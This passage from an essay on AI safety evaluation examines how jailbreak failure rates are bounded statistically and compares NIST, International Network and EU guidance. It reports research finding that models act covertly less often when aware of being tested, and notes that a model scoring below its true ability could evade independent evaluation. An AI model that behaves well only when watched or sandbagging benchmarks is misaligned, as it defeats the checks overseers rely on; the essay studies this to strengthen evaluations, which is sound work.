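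$$\text{real failure rate} = \frac{\text{measured failure rate}}{1-a}$$

With a = 90%, a measured rate of 1 in 19,500 would mean a real rate of 1 in 1,950. An attacker's chance of success within 1,000 attempts would then be 40%, rather than the 5% implied by the measured rate. If the model recognised every test, the results would put no upper limit on the real rate.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported experimental evidence that this happens. OpenAI's models acted covertly less often when they were more aware of being tested, and more often when they were less aware. The experiments show that good behaviour in a test can partly be a reaction to the test, but they don't give a value of *a* for a current safety test, because the models are now old and the experiments weren't about jailbreaks.

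Searching a model's reasoning for remarks such as "this seems to be an evaluation" isn't enough to establish whether it recognised a test. The International Network recommends reporting such remarks, but warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still an open research problem. A tester can send pairs of prompts that differ only in an obvious cue, such as a fictional company name, and compare the failure rates. A difference would show that the cue matters, but finding none would be weaker evidence that recognising a test has no effect, because the model may have noticed another cue that the tester left in both versions.

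Some of these limits require other kinds of evidence. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge the argument that researchers should study models' internal workings instead of relying on their outputs, to reduce the risk of deception. Monitoring real use after release also helps, because the model then receives the requests that the test was meant to represent. But monitoring finds failures only after they happen, which is too late for the most serious harms.

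### How official guidance compares

American guidance on automated tests is still a draft. NIST, the American standards institute that CAISI belongs to, announced the draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. It took comments until 31 March, and the International Network still referred readers to the draft in July. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and notes that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective but can be useful when time, expertise or money is short.

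According to the comment from researchers at Princeton University, the draft lists attention to worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice in high-stakes risk assessment, and treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated trials to be a basic requirement. In a study of 14 models used by agents, they ran each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which included consistency between runs, improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

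The International Network's guidance builds on the NIST draft, and the table compares it with the European code.

| Requirement | International Network | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and attempts | Warns that the number of attempts affects results | Testers should match the abilities of likely misusers, but it sets no number of attempts |
| Upper bound | Report uncertainty, and consider worst-case statistics for risk assessment | Large enough samples and a safety margin, with no figures |
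| Judge errors | Compare the judge with people on a representative sample | Suggests steps against labelling bias, such as reporting agreement between annotators |
| Adapted attacks | Out of scope | Test safety measures against jailbreaks and fine-tuning |
| Repeatable configuration | Detailed list of records and logs | Results must be reproducible |
| Protected grader | Isolate the test and look for cheating | Reduce the risk that the model deceives its evaluators |
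| Rule set in advance | Preregister, though interpreting results is out of scope | Define and justify what level of risk is acceptable |

The network's guidance mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It explicitly leaves out tests of safeguards, including automated tests of refusals, so a developer can't cite it as official support for a release decision based on an attack success rate. Most of its advice on judges, logs and uncertainty would still improve safeguard tests.

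The European code comes closer to meeting the seven requirements. Developers who follow it must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. The safety margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's abilities, and for the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate evaluation time for most risks and methods. The code also normally requires independent evaluators.

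The code lets each developer set its own acceptable failure rates. Two companies could choose rates a hundred times apart and both argue that they had followed it. The safety framework, which contains the acceptance criteria, need not be confirmed until two weeks before release. By then a developer may have seen most of the results, so meeting the deadline doesn't prove that the limits were set before the results were known.

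A model doesn't need independent evaluators if it is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. To qualify for this exception, it must score no higher than the earlier model on light-weight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The exception avoids pointless repetition, but a model that scored below its true ability on those benchmarks could qualify when it shouldn't.

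The code is also narrow. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and the risks every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model would have to set its own limits. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, published in August, that gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests.

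### Is this too much to ask?

The most obvious objection to larger tests is their cost, and it is partly right. Beyer and colleagues note that strong attacks can take hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so larger tests would exclude researchers with small budgets. At its default settings, the GCG attack would need about 100 million forward passes for 400 prompts.

Repeated sampling usually costs less than skilled attackers or human labels, and can cost far less. At the prices Broadwater reported, collecting and grading 58,000 short responses would cost about $5, and 23 million would cost about $2,000. Those prices are for inexpensive models. A large reasoning model would cost much more, but a company that spends millions on training can still afford the sampling.

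The objection is decisive for long agent tasks. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 58,000 attempts at its simulated network attack could use nearly 6 trillion tokens. Nobody will run that test, and a developer can't claim a failure rate of 1 in 19,500 without running it. The case for release would have to rest on other protections, such as limits on what the agent can access.

Small tests are also useful when an effect is large. If an attack succeeds on 50 prompts out of 50, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 94%, which is more than enough to block a release. But if it fails on all 50, the upper bound is still 5.8%, or about one in 17. A small test can therefore prove a model unsafe much more easily than it can prove one safe.

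Beyer and colleagues also cite research showing that 100 well-chosen questions can closely predict a model's score on MMLU, which has more than 15,000. This works because the score is an average and the questions were selected to predict it. Such a subset is not particularly likely to include the one prompt in 10,000 on which the model fails.

Machine learning has advanced despite flawed measurements. Image generators, for instance, improved rapidly although researchers criticised the standard metrics for disagreeing with human perception. This is a good argument for letting researchers keep using noisy tests, since others can correct a mistaken result later. It is a weaker argument for relying on such tests in release decisions, because a developer can't always correct a mistaken release, particularly with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

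The history of attacks on image classifiers is less encouraging. Beyer and colleagues point out that the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and partly blame faulty evaluations that hid which defences worked. Research on these attacks is a closer parallel to jailbreak research than image generation is, because it also involves an adversary.

Finally, no other method can grade as much text as a model judge. Beyer and colleagues use this to argue for improving judges gradually, and the argument is convincing within limits. The seven requirements allow a model judge, but the developer must know how often it misses harm and have people confirm its flags. Where software can check the outcome directly, the developer should use software instead of a judge.

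### Cheap tests screen and costly tests decide

A developer can keep most of the savings from single-pass evaluation by using it to decide what to test next. The International Network suggests using automated tests this way, as a baseline or a screen alongside regular human review. The European code also allows lighter automated tests during development that need not be as rigorous as the full assessment. An example framework that METR (2025) derived from the code sets trigger points for both the lighter tests and the full assessment.

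| Stage | What the developer runs | What the result can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Every new version | One response and one verdict on 400 harmful prompts, plus a set of harmless ones | Whether to stop and investigate |
| Possible release | Many responses per prompt at the deployed settings, with human labels for all flags and a random sample of passes | Whether to continue to the final test |
| Final version | Adapted attacks and a large sample, judged by a rule fixed in advance, with outside evaluators where possible | Whether to release |
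| After release | Monitoring of real use, and new tests when the model, the filters or the judge changes | Whether to restrict or withdraw the model |

The 400-prompt screen is good at finding large changes. Suppose the flagged rate is normally 1%, and the developer investigates whenever there are ten or more flags. If the rate rises to 5%, the screen will trigger an investigation more than 99% of the time, while an unchanged model will trigger one less than 1% of the time.

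The screen is almost useless for detecting rare failures. If a model's failure rate rises tenfold, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000, 400 responses have only an 18% chance of including a failure. A screen that finds no failures should therefore never replace the final test. The developer still saves money because most versions never reach the final test.

The screen also needs a judge that has few misses, even if it raises more false alarms. The HarmBench classifier would therefore be a better choice than Qwen2.5-7B. Gao's error rates imply about 64 false alarms for 400 refusals, and checking them would cost roughly $120 at the price Souly and colleagues paid for human labels.

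Beyer and colleagues propose a similar division for research, in which each benchmark has a small set of prompts for quick experiments and a full set for the main claims. They warn that people may come to accept results from the small set as sufficient, and want the documentation to state what each set can and can't support. Commercial deadlines tempt developers in the same way, so the release rule should specify the final test and not allow any earlier result to replace it.
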